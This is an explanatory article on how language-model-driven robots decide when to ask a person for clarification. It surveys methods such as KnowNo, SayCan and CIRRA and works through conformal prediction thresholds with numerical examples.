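# How Language-Instructed Robots Decide When to Ask for Help

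## Why a robot must choose between acting and asking

A language-instructed robot receives its tasks in ordinary sentences instead of programs written for each job. In many recent designs, a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, turns the sentence into robot actions. People leave details out of their instructions because a human listener would fill them in or ask. The robot must likewise either act on the most likely interpretation or ask. Roboticists have studied this choice for years, and since 2023 one branch of the work has used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an upper limit on how often the robot gets a task wrong.

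The field's usual example comes from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). A person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The paper's system, KnowNo (from "Know When You Don't Know"), gives a language model the instruction and a written description of the scene. The model writes four possible next steps, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave and putting the metal one in. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", in case none of the four is right. The model then gives each option a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the options whose scores pass a cutoff form the prediction set. If only the plastic bowl passes, the robot goes ahead. If both bowls pass, it asks which one the person meant before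 moving its arm.

### The planner and the low-level policy

The robot uses two separate pieces of software. The planner, a language model (or a vision-language model, which also takes in images), turns the instruction into the next action, described in words. The low-level policy, a controller, turns that description, such as "pick up the plastic bowl", into physical movement.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system for a mobile one-armed robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge". For each skill, a language model computes how probable the label is as the next step of the instruction, and a separate learned function estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest result,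 adds it to the list of steps so far and repeats until the top choice is "done". When told about a spilled drink, the robot finds a sponge, picks it up and brings it over.

Ahn and colleagues counted planning failures and movement failures separately. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Most of the gap between planning and completion presumably comes from the low-level policy. Asking the person to clarify the instruction would not close it, because a robot that cannot hold a bowl will fail even if it knows which bowl the person meant.

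KnowNo's success guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever action the planner proposes. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) call this assumption unrealistic. Their system asks a question when the instruction is ambiguous, and asks a person to correct the robot's movement when none of the policy's proposed motions would work. Correcting a movement takes far more effort than answering a question, so a robot should not confuse the two requests.

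### Ambiguity and ignorance

Doubt within the planner also has two sources, one of which is the instruction. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, defines an instruction as ambiguous if, given the state of the environment, at least one step of the plan leaves several possible choices. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous when there are three cups on the table but clear when there is only one. The ambiguity therefore depends on both the sentence and the scene, and more computation can't remove it because only the person knows which cup they meant.

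The other source of uncertainty is the model's own lack of ability or knowledge. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses the standard term for this, epistemic uncertainty. A more capable or better-informed model would not have this uncertainty.

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) classes the two-bowls example, a choice between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave, as an instruction that becomes clear once the planner considers safety. A planner that has learned that metal is unsafe in a microwave does not need to ask. If the choice is between a ceramic and a plastic bowl, the instruction is ambiguous again, because both are safe and only the person can say which one they want. The two-bowls example is therefore slightly awkward as the field's standard illustration of ambiguity, since whether the robot should ask depends partly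 on how good its planner is.

The two kinds of doubt can produce the same scores. Suppose the planner gives 0.5 to each bowl. It might do so because the person could have meant either one, or because the model doesn't know what metal does in a microwave, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Asking the person would resolve the doubt in both cases, but in the second, a better planner would not have needed to ask.

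Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo on one set of kitchen tasks with two language models, Google's PaLM-2L and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. Both reached a correct plan in 87% of cases, but the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5. Because the tasks came from the same distribution, the additional questions must have come from the model. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's bias towards the answer letters D and E over A and B, which is unrelated to the content of the tasks.

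Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no further knowledge can reduce. Some researchers classify ambiguity as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the same researchers contradict this by proposing to reduce it by asking the user. It seems more accurate to say that the model cannot reduce ambiguity on its own. The paper also suggests a practical way to separate ambiguity from the model's ignorance. One can test for ignorance by varying the model and seeing whether the answers change, then test for ambiguity by varying the clarification added to the instruction.

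A planner can also miss an ambiguity entirely, in which case no low score will flag it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often language models asked for clarification when a helper told them to place a piece in a shared task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 asked on 6.2% of turns when the pieces were images and 8.8% when they were text. Not every turn called for a question, so these percentages alone do not prove a fault, but the model also asked too rarely to show that it was targeting the confusable pieces. Robot builders probably cannot rely on a modern model to ask when it is in doubt.

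### Over-asking and overstepping

The robot can make the choice between acting and asking badly in two directions. Over-asking means asking although the instruction was clear. Overstepping means acting without asking and being wrong. Liang and colleagues turned both into rates:

- The overask rate is the number of clear tasks on which the robot was uncertain, divided by the number of clear tasks.
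- The overstep rate is the number of times the robot was certain and wrong, divided by the number of times it was certain.

Because the denominators differ, a robot can have a high overstep rate even if it makes few unassisted mistakes overall. A robot that acts alone on 10 of 100 tasks and gets 2 of them wrong has an overstep rate of 20%, although it made unassisted mistakes on only 2% of all tasks. The overstep rate measures how far one can trust the robot when it does not ask.

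Lowering the cutoff prevents some wrong actions but adds unnecessary questions, and raising it does the reverse. Suppose a person wants the plastic bowl but says only "put the bowl in the microwave", and a mediocre planner gives 0.70 to the metal bowl and 0.22 to the plastic one. When the person instead says "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", the planner gives 0.66 to plastic and 0.26 to metal. With the cutoff at 0.5, one option passes in each case, so the robot acts both times and microwaves the metal bowl the first time. With the cutoff at 0.2, two options pass in each case, so the robot asks both times. The first question prevents a fire, but the second is unnecessary because the person has already said "plastic".

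No cutoff handles both cases correctly, because one low enough to include the plastic bowl at 0.22 in the first case also includes the metal bowl at 0.26 in the second. Across many tasks, lowering the cutoff lets more options pass, so the robot asks for help more often. This prevents some wrong actions, but it also makes the robot ask in some cases where it would have acted correctly. Reducing both wrong actions and unnecessary questions requires scores that better separate clear instructions from ambiguous ones.

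The help rate, the share of cases in which the robot asks, does not show which error the robot is making. In one test by Ren and colleagues, a two-armed robot received only ambiguous instructions, such as a request to pass an object over without saying where the person was standing. The robot asked in 92% of cases, none of which counted as over-asking by the definition above. Liang and colleagues add that a robot may be right to ask but still ask the wrong question. For example, when told to bring a soda, it may offer Coke, Sprite or an apple.

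### Asking for help before 2023

Robots asked for help in words well before large language models existed. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014), a team of small robots assembled IKEA tables from a 48-step plan. Before and after each step, the program compared the tracked positions of the parts with the conditions for that step. For example, a robot has to be holding a table leg before it can screw the leg in. Some condition failed roughly every two minutes. The program then worked out what a person could do to fix the problem and searched for the sentence that a listener would most probably interpret correctly. With several white legs in view, "Hand me the white leg" is ambiguous, so the program preferred a longer request that specified the leg on the black table.

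*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* focuses mainly on how to phrase the request. Deciding when to ask was easy, because sensors can detect a failed condition. But an ambiguous instruction doesn't make any such condition fail. The robot grips the metal bowl, puts it in the microwave and shuts the door, and every check passes. The action is wrong only because it isn't what the person intended, and the motion-tracking cameras of 2014 could not have detected that.

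Most of the first planners built on large language models did not try to decide when to ask for help. SayCan always runs its top-scoring skill, even when another scores almost as high, and has no option to ask. Ahn and colleagues list ambiguous references among its weaknesses. Their test may have understated the problem, since human raters judged each run against the text of the instruction. A robot told to bring a fruit could be counted as successful even if it brought one the person did not want.

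*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) extended SayCan with feedback in words. One version, presented as a case study, lets the robot ask a person questions. After each step, the language model adds either "and continue" or "and ask" to its output, and if it adds "and ask", it then writes a question. The prompt contains sample dialogues. In one, a robot sent for a drink goes to the counter and asks whether the person has a preference. In others, it asks what is on the table or whether its gripper is holding a thin chocolate bar. Because the model decides when to ask by imitating these examples, a user who wants fewer mistakes or fewer interruptions has to rewrite them and see what happens.

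Ren and colleagues criticized this approach because it takes careful prompt-writing to keep the robot from relying on people too much, and because nothing ties the robot's questions to a particular level of success. They tested a simple related method in which the model labels its own proposed action "Certain" or "Uncertain". It did quite well at some levels of success, but the user could not choose the level.

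### Uncertainty alignment

KnowNo lets the user set a target success rate, the share of tasks that the robot must get right, including those where it needed help. In MIT Technology Review's *These robots know when to ask for help* (2023), Anirudha Majumdar, KnowNo's senior author, said that people may accept a few mistakes from a cleaning robot in return for not having to supervise it, while a medical robot should be extremely cautious. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to compute the cutoff from labelled examples, so that the prediction set contains the right action at least as often as the target rate.

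A robot that asked about everything would meet any target success rate, provided that people answered correctly, but people would not want to live with it. Ren and colleagues therefore set two aims, which they jointly call uncertainty alignment. The robot should seek enough help to reach the success rate the user has specified (calibrated confidence) and as little as possible beyond that (minimal help).

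In kitchen tests with a physical robot, KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67%. A version that never asked, and always took the highest-scoring option, planned correctly in 62% of cases. A simpler method, which adds options in order of score until their total passes a set level, needed help in 81% of cases to plan as well as KnowNo. Many of the tasks were ambiguous by design, which partly explains why KnowNo asked so often.

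"Minimal help" also has a narrower meaning in KnowNo's mathematics than in ordinary speech. KnowNo minimises the average number of options in the prediction set, under an assumption about the quality of the scores. Cutting a set from four options to two therefore counts as an improvement, although the robot interrupts the person once in either case. Ren and colleagues leave minimising the number of interruptions to future work.

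## How a robot measures its doubt about an instruction

To ask for help only when it is in doubt, a robot needs a number for that doubt, or at least a yes-or-no signal. A language model provides probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, but not for actions. Several methods convert these token probabilities into a confidence score for an action, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave.

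### Planning as a multiple-choice question

KnowNo turns each planning step into a multiple-choice question. In one kitchen scene that Ren and colleagues describe, a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi stand on the counter, and the person says "Put the Coke in the drawer please" without saying which drawer. The scoring goes like this:

1. The program gives the language model the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes, each with four possible next steps. The model then writes four next steps for the new scene. Here they include putting the Coke in the top drawer, putting it in the bottom drawer and picking up the Pepsi.
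2. The program adds "an option not listed here".
3. It shuffles the five options and labels them A to E.
4. It shows the model the scene, the instruction and the list, and asks for the correct option as a single letter. The program then reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the five letters as its next token. Scaled to add up to 1, these are the confidence scores.

The worked examples in the first step are meant to make the four options differ in meaning. If two options both had the robot put a sponge in the top drawer and differed only in wording, the model would split its probability between them and appear uncertain about the action when it was not. Ren and colleagues think of the four options as representatives of the meanings to which the model gives the most probability, with the fifth covering everything else.

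Because the scores add up to 1, each one depends on what else is on the list. They also measure the model's preference among the options, which isn't quite the same as how clear the instruction is. In another kitchen scene, with a Sprite, a Coke and two drawers, the person says "Put the soda in the drawer", so four actions fit. Only putting the Coke in the top drawer scored high enough to enter KnowNo's prediction set, so the robot had no reason to ask. That happened to be exactly what the person meant. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the language model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had wanted the middle drawer, the scores would have been the same and the robot would have used the wrong drawer without asking.

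### Why the probability of a sentence is a poor score

The detour through letters may seem unnecessary, since a language model can already assign a probability to a whole sentence. If a sentence y consists of the tokens σ₁ to σₖ, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁)

Every factor is at most 1, so an additional token can never raise the product. Long sentences therefore score worse than short ones for reasons unrelated to the instruction. In Ren and colleagues' tests, for example, a request to put "a handful of receptacles" to the right of the blue block could mean two bowls or three. The action "put yellow bowl and blue bowl to the right of blue block" has 12 words, and the version with a third bowl has 15. If the model gave every word a probability of 0.8, the first sentence would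 score 0.069 and the second would score 0.035, about half as much, only because it is three words longer.

The usual correction for length is to average over the tokens. Perplexity, a standard measure in language modelling, does this:

perplexity(y) = exp(−(1/k) × Σ log p(σᵢ | σ₁, …, σᵢ₋₁))

In the example both sentences have a perplexity of 1.25, so the length penalty is gone.

Ren and colleagues compared letter scores with both kinds of sentence score in a simulated tabletop task, where a robot arm moves coloured blocks and bowls. They set the target success rate at 85% each time. The instructions had three kinds of ambiguity: attribute (an unusual word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl), spatial (a vague position, such as "next to") and numeric (a vague quantity, such as "a few blocks"). The table gives the help rate for each kind of score.

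| Ambiguity | Variance in option length | Letters | Sentence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.52 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Spatial | 2.81 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Numeric | 8.51 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the robot used sentence scores on instructions with numeric ambiguity, it asked for help every time. Its prediction sets held about four of the five options on average, compared with about two when it used letters. Ren and colleagues say that sentence scores do worse as the options vary more in length. The sizes of the prediction sets support this. The help rates support it less clearly, because the gap between the two methods is about the same for attribute and spatial ambiguity, and a trend would be hard to establish from only three settings.

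More surprisingly, perplexity did no better than the raw product even though it corrects for length, so length was probably not the whole problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format also elicits more accurate confidence from the model. One possible reason is that a sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning. The model may give an action a high probability but put most of it on a different phrasing, and averaging over tokens doesn't correct for that.

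### Biases in the letters

Labeling the options with letters also biases the scores. GPT-3.5 was biased toward D and E over A and B, which made the robot ask for help more often. That finding dates from 2023 and covers one model that is now old, so anyone who uses letter scores with a newer model would have to measure its bias again.

Shuffling the options only partly corrects for a model's bias toward certain letters. Without shuffling, "an option not listed here" would always sit at E, and a model biased toward E would always favour it. Shuffling spreads the bias across the options, so it favours none of them over many scenes. In any one scene, though, the right action still gets a lower score if it lands on A than if it lands on E. This makes the scores noisier, so the cutoff must be lower to catch the right action as often. With GPT-3.5 the prediction sets held 2.50 options on average,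 compared with 2.22 for PaLM-2L. Asking the same question with the letters in several orders and averaging the scores could cancel most of the bias, but it would take several times as many queries.

### Counting answers over repeated runs

Letter scores also require access to the model's token probabilities, which not all models provide. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* tested three OpenAI models and could get these probabilities from GPT-4.1 but not from GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. A robot whose planner runs on a model without this access needs a score computed from the model's text alone.

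A robot can measure its doubt by asking its language model the same question many times, with small changes to the prompt, and counting the answers. Ren and colleagues tested a version of this as an alternative to KnowNo. They ran each multiple-choice question 20 times, with a different random selection of worked examples in the prompt each time, and scored each option by the share of runs in which the model chose it. If the model chooses the plastic bowl in 12 runs and the metal one in 8, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4.

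At some settings, running the model 20 times gave a high success rate with little help. But it takes 20 times as much computation, and the robot has to wait or run the queries in parallel. Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee that the model is right. In some scenes, all 20 runs missed the correct option, which then scored zero, the same as an option that makes no sense. Past some point, asking for more help no longer improved the success rate because the options shown to the person didn't include the correct one.

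### Asking the model how sure it is

Prompting the model to label its own certainty takes less computation. Ren and colleagues tested this with a prompt containing a few examples, after which the model outputs "Certain" or "Uncertain". The label can signal that the robot should ask for help, but it comes without a list of candidate actions, so the robot has no options to offer.

The test may have been a little unfair to the method. In one of the example exchanges that Ren and colleagues print, the instruction is to put the yellow box in front of "the cyan receptacle", but the model's action puts it in front of the blue block and is labeled "Certain". A receptacle in these tasks is a bowl, so the action is wrong and the label looks like a mistake. The method might have done somewhat better with a cleaner prompt.

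Ren and colleagues also had the model list all the letters that could be correct. This method performed worst of all those that could ask for help. It succeeded in only 35% of cases with spatial ambiguity.

A finer-grained method is to have the model assign a probability to each candidate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* tested this in a puzzle without a robot that poses much the same problem. A person, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four blocks. A vision-language model, the Worker, sees 24 similar-looking pieces and has to place the ones the Helper describes. The researchers compared two measures of GPT-4.1's confidence. One was the probability it gave to the number identifying the piece it placed. The other was the confidence it stated when asked separately for a distribution over all the pieces.

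GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time, but its token probabilities averaged 0.97. When asked how confident it was, it gave an average of 0.55, which is close to its actual accuracy. A robot also needs its confidence to be higher on the moves it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct move has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The stated confidence scored 0.648 and the token probabilities 0.644, so asking the model was hardly better than using its token probabilities for identifying mistakes.

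### When two objects look alike

In the puzzle study, researchers measured the model's doubt as the entropy of the probabilities it stated for the pieces, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The entropy is 0 when the model gives one piece all the probability and about 3.2 when it gives all 24 pieces equal probability.

As one would hope, entropy rose with the error rate when the instructions became vaguer. Between over-specified and vague instructions, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and the entropy from 1.29 to 2.77. However, adding pieces that resembled the target raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the entropy.

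The reason seems to be that the models moved their confidence from one piece to another instead of dividing it among the look-alikes. When the researchers swapped a board of distinct pieces for one with look-alikes, the top choice changed on 38% of the turns with images. Of those changes, 79% went to a piece from the look-alike group, compared with about 15% expected by chance. The models were then nearly as confident in the wrong piece as they had been in the right one.

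A robot facing two similar bowls is supposed to show its doubt by giving each a middling score. If its planner behaves like the models in the puzzle, it may instead give one bowl a high score, and the robot won't ask which bowl was meant. The effect could be weaker in a kitchen with two bowls, which is much simpler than a board of 24 abstract pieces, but the risk is a reason to test instructions involving look-alike objects separately instead of relying on an average over all instructions.

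### Doubt that a question cannot settle

A low score can also mean that the robot is unable to do what the person wants. If someone tells a tabletop arm to mop the floor, asking which floor will not help. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) therefore sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible ones. The system first estimates how uncertain the language model is about a command. If the model is uncertain, the system prompts it again with information about the robot's situation to decide whether the command is ambiguous or infeasible. The robot asks a question only if the command is ambiguous.

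Park and colleagues tested the system on a simulated tabletop and on a dataset of commands they had labelled with the three categories. The order of the steps is a weakness because a command that the model is wrongly sure about counts as clear and never reaches the feasibility check.

### Training the model to signal ambiguity

Researchers can also train a model to output its level of doubt, instead of extracting it from a model built for other purposes. Ren and colleagues tried something like this with GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and gave up. GPT-3 had very low accuracy on their multiple-choice questions, and after training on thousands of examples it had only memorised the examples.

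In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had more success with a small vision-language model of about two billion parameters. They added four special tokens to its vocabulary. One marks an instruction as ambiguous, one marks it as resolved, and the other two make the robot act or refuse. When the model outputs the token for ambiguity, the program stops the arm's control loop and asks the person the model's question. The answer goes into the dialogue history, and the model reassesses the instruction. The arm moves only after the model outputs the token for acting, which it should do only if the object is there and the task is possible.

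To teach the model these signals, Lin and colleagues had a much larger language model write 1,150 dialogues about 410 images of the robot's workspace, and checked them by hand. They then trained the part that controls the arm on 410 demonstrations. They had to leave the planner unchanged at this stage because even partly retraining it for movement erased its ability to hold the dialogue.

Lin and colleagues report that their system clearly outperformed existing methods on 11 real-world tasks, including pouring water from one of several cups and stacking blocks in an order the person had not specified. But every task and every training dialogue starts with an ambiguous instruction. Success on these tasks therefore cannot show whether the robot refrains from asking when the instruction is clear, since a robot that always asked would do just as well. The program also checks only which token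 the model outputs, so there is no setting for how often the robot asks.

### Checking the instruction against a list of skills

*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses two pass-or-fail checks instead of a score. Its household robot may receive a new instruction while it is still busy with an earlier one. Before fitting the new task into its plan, the robot checks that each action in the instruction matches exactly one of its skills, and that the action's location is stated or can be inferred from the surroundings. If either check fails, the robot asks a question and offers a short list of possible answers instead of guessing.

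The advantage is that the reason for a question is always explicit. "Turn off the lamp too" fails because it doesn't say which room the lamp is in. But the two conditions cover only skills and places, and many ambiguities concern objects. "Put the bowl in the microwave" names one skill and one place, so it would seem to pass even if there were two bowls on the same counter. Another weakness is that a language model decides whether the conditions hold, so the robot inherits that model's mistakes.

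Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 120 written episodes, of which 21 called for a question. The others called for combining the new task with the current one, putting it in the queue or dropping everything for it. The system chose the right response in 74.2% of episodes with a language model of eight billion parameters, and in 91.6% with one of 32 billion. Most of the smaller model's 31 errors were questions, so it asked needlessly in at least 16 of the 99 episodes that did not call for a question. The system tends to ask too often, which is safer than asking too little but a nuisance.

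Whether a question counts as needless depends on rules the researchers set. Under one rule, a vague destination never identifies a room, so the correct response to "The kitchen recycling goes out too" is to ask where to take it. This rule accounts for nine of the 21 episodes that call for a question. Many households would probably find the question silly after the first time, and a robot that remembered the answer would not need to ask again. Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a humanoid robot, but those trials did not test how it handles ambiguity.

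### Whether models ask without being told to

All these methods add something to the language model. Two studies from 2026 suggest that recent models still need such additions, because they can't be relied on to ask when an instruction is unclear.

In the puzzle task from *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 16.7% of turns when it saw the pieces as images, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4.1 and 6.2% for the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5 asked more often on turns where the AI Worker in the original recordings had placed a wrong piece (22.3%) than on turns where the Worker had been right (11.1%). When it read descriptions of the pieces instead, it asked on 23.8% of turns overall, but no longer asked much more often on the turns the Worker had got wrong. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 shows that a newer model doesn't necessarily ask more often than the one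 before it.

The models held back more often when their stated belief was spread out, so they were using their doubt to some extent. But that doubt only weakly predicted whether a move was wrong. On the turns where the models placed a piece, the entropy of their belief separated wrong moves from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. A robot that asked for help whenever the entropy was above its median would ask before 57–68% of the wrong moves, but also before 41–48% of the correct ones.

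Such a weak signal can also mislead people. The researchers showed recorded moves to 167 participants who could not see the board and asked them whether to accept each one. When the Worker's messages described the piece it had placed but expressed no doubt, participants accepted 57% of the wrong moves and 79% of the correct ones. When doubt was added to about half of the wrong moves only, they accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the correct ones. When the model's entropy determined which messages expressed doubt, they accepted 50% of the wrong moves and 60% of the correct ones. These last rates were not statistically significantly different from those without expressions of doubt, so the signal may have done no harm, but there is no evidence that it helped.

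The other study, *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026), tested whether 22 vision-language models would ask for a better view when they could not see enough to answer. In one scenario, blocks hide an object, and the model can ask the person to move them. In others, the image is blurred, the sketch has too few strokes or the camera points the wrong way. In the main test, the model chose from a list that contained four possible answers, "I do not know" and one or more requests for help. If it chose a request, it got a new image and another turn. Asking therefore took little initiative, because the list already included the right request.

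Few models asked for help. When the object was behind the blocks, GPT-5.2 made practically no requests and got 0% of the answers right. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports that accuracy in this scenario averaged 8.2% across all 22 models, compared with 98.3% when the object was in plain view. The low figures are partly due to the test's design. De Min and colleagues removed every image that the models could identify at first sight at least a quarter of the time, so guessing was bound to fail. The test is still informative because a model that asked would have got a clear view of the object.

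Larger models did not ask for help more often. In the InternVL3 family of open models, the smallest version asked 0.7 times per question, and a version eight times as large asked 0.3 times. De Min and colleagues attribute the small model's extra requests to its being less inclined to answer "I do not know", rather than to better judgement. The Decoder describes a further experiment that supports this. When the researchers replaced the useful requests with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch, models that had seemed inclined to ask chose these just as readily, and one model's request rate rose from 37% to 49%.

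De Min and colleagues also improved two models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The models' scores rose from 4.5% and 11.0% to 37.4% and 38.6%, ahead of the best untrained model at 34.0%. The reward for a correct answer had to be higher than the reward for a request for help. When the two were equal, the model asked for help endlessly and its accuracy fell to 5.4%.

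Neither study involved a robot, and the newest model in either was GPT-5.5, so later models may well do better. ProactiveBench also tests for missing visual information, whereas an ambiguous instruction lacks information that only the person has. Still, both studies found models that mostly acted or gave up when a simple request would have solved the problem.

### From a score to an error rate

Suppose a user wants the robot to be right 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method, which would add options until their scores totalled 0.85. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this would meet the user's target. In their tests, however, the results did not match the target. In a task where a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's tastes, the simpler method planned 76% of trials correctly with a target of 58%. In the kitchen, it planned 87% correctly with a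 target of 76%. Exceeding the target is safe, but it means asking for help more often than necessary. With a target of 75% in the food task, the simpler method asked for help at 87% of steps, compared with 58% for KnowNo.

GPT-4.1 was instead overconfident in the puzzle, with a confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 53%. A user who trusted that confidence score would expect 3 mistakes in 100 moves and get 47. Confidence scores can therefore be too high or too low compared with the success rate, depending on the model and the task, and one can't tell which from the scores alone.

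The puzzle researchers corrected GPT-4.1's scores by dividing the logarithms of its probabilities by 16.5, which flattened the probabilities until the average confidence matched the accuracy. To find that number, they needed moves for which they already knew the right piece. The correction fixed only the average, and the corrected scores separated correct moves from wrong ones no better than before, with an AUROC of 0.62.

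The user therefore needs labelled examples to know how often the robot will be wrong. Conformal prediction uses them to set the cutoff directly, without correcting the scores first. It depends only on how the scores rank, so it still works when the model is uniformly overconfident.

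## Setting the threshold for asking with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a calibration set, which consists of example scenarios in which someone has marked the right action. The planner scores the options in each scenario as it would for a new instruction, and the program records the right action's score. The program then sets the threshold just low enough for the right action to pass in slightly more than the required share of the examples. For instance, a user who wants the robot to get 80% of tasks right sets ε, the tolerated failure rate, to 0.2.

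### From labelled examples to a threshold

KnowNo's procedure, as Ren and colleagues describe it, has five steps:

1. Collect N scenarios, each with a scene, an instruction and what the person really wanted. Have the planner write its options for each one, and mark the correct option.
2. For each scenario, compute the nonconformity score, which is one minus the confidence score of the correct option. It is high when the planner doubted the right answer.
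3. Sort the N nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a confidence score of at least 1 − q. These options are the prediction set.
5. If the set holds exactly one option, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

One of Ren and colleagues' calibration scenes contains an apple and a dirty sponge, and the person says "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The planner gives a confidence of 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost bin. If that is the right action, the scene's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

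Suppose there are 19 such scenes, with these nonconformity scores in order:

0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.16, 0.21, 0.27, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.49, 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, 0.72, 0.79, 0.86, 0.91, 0.97

With ε = 0.2, the position is 20 × 0.8 = 16. The sixteenth score is 0.79, so the threshold is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. In the two-bowls scene from Ren and colleagues, the planner gives 0.44 to microwaving the plastic bowl, 0.41 to microwaving the metal bowl, 0.08 to putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin, 0.03 to putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin, and 0.04 to "an option not listed here". Only the two microwave options reach 0.21, so the robot asks which bowl the person meant. If the apple scene came up as a new task, the robot would act without asking, because the second-best option scored 0.20, just below the threshold.

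Other targets give other thresholds for the same 19 scores:

| Target success rate | Position | q | Threshold | Options kept in the two-bowls scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
| 80% | 16 | 0.79 | 0.21 | both bowls in the microwave |
| 90% | 18 | 0.91 | 0.09 | both bowls in the microwave |
| 95% | 19 | 0.97 | 0.03 | all five |

At a target of 60%, the threshold is higher than every score in the scene, so the prediction set is empty. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, explain that empty sets appear mainly when the required coverage is low, and sometimes when an input fits none of the known categories. One of their remedies is to fall back on an ordinary classifier, so a robot would carry out the top-scoring option. KnowNo would ask for help instead, because it acts only when the set holds exactly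 one option. Asking seems better here, since the bowls have close scores of 0.44 and 0.41. Higher targets lower the threshold, and once it is 0.2 or lower the set cannot be empty, because five scores that add up to 1 always include one of at least 0.2.

A target above 95% would need position 20, but there are only 19 scores. The program then has to keep every option, so the robot asks every time. In general, with N examples, the tolerated failure rate can be no lower than 1/(N + 1).

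### Why the right action passes often enough

The procedure guarantees that the prediction set contains the correct action with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee, called coverage, requires only that the calibration scenarios and the new scenario be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Scenarios drawn independently from one fixed source of tasks meet this condition, but it may fail if the robot moves to a different kitchen after calibration.

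Let k be the position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, and let κ be the nonconformity score of the correct action in the new scenario. The robot doesn't know which action is correct, so it doesn't know κ, but the argument holds anyway.

1. The correct action is in the prediction set if its confidence score, 1 − κ, is at least 1 − q. This is the same as κ ≤ q.
2. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, κ ≤ q holds whenever fewer than k calibration scores are smaller than κ. In other words, κ is among the k smallest of all N + 1 scores.
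3. By exchangeability, κ is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 positions in the ordering. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(N + 1).
4. Because k is at least (N + 1)(1 − ε), this probability is at least 1 − ε.

In the example with 19 scenes, the probability is 16/20, which equals the 80% target. Rounding up adds less than 1/(N + 1), so coverage is at or slightly above the target. The third step assumes that no two scores are equal. Ties can only raise coverage, since an action whose score equals the threshold still passes.

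The guarantee holds even if the planner's scores are poor, because the proof doesn't depend on their quality. Suppose the scores have nothing to do with the task. The right action is then no more likely to pass the threshold than any other option, so a threshold that catches it 80% of the time must let through 80% of all options, or four out of five on average. The robot therefore asks for help almost every time. The extra questions in Ren and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5 were a milder version of this.

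### The luck of a single calibration set

The 80% in the example is an average over both the new task and the random choice of the 19 calibration scenes. In practice, someone calibrates a robot once and then uses the same threshold for a long time. If the 19 scenes were unusually easy, the threshold is too high, and the robot will miss its target for as long as it uses that threshold.

One can calculate this risk. For a fixed threshold q, coverage is the share of all possible tasks in which the correct action's nonconformity score is at most q. If the scores vary continuously, coverage has the same distribution across calibration sets as the k-th smallest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, which is Beta(k, N + 1 − k). For N = 19 and k = 16, mean coverage is 0.8, but 13% of calibration sets give coverage below 0.7, and 1% below about 0.56.

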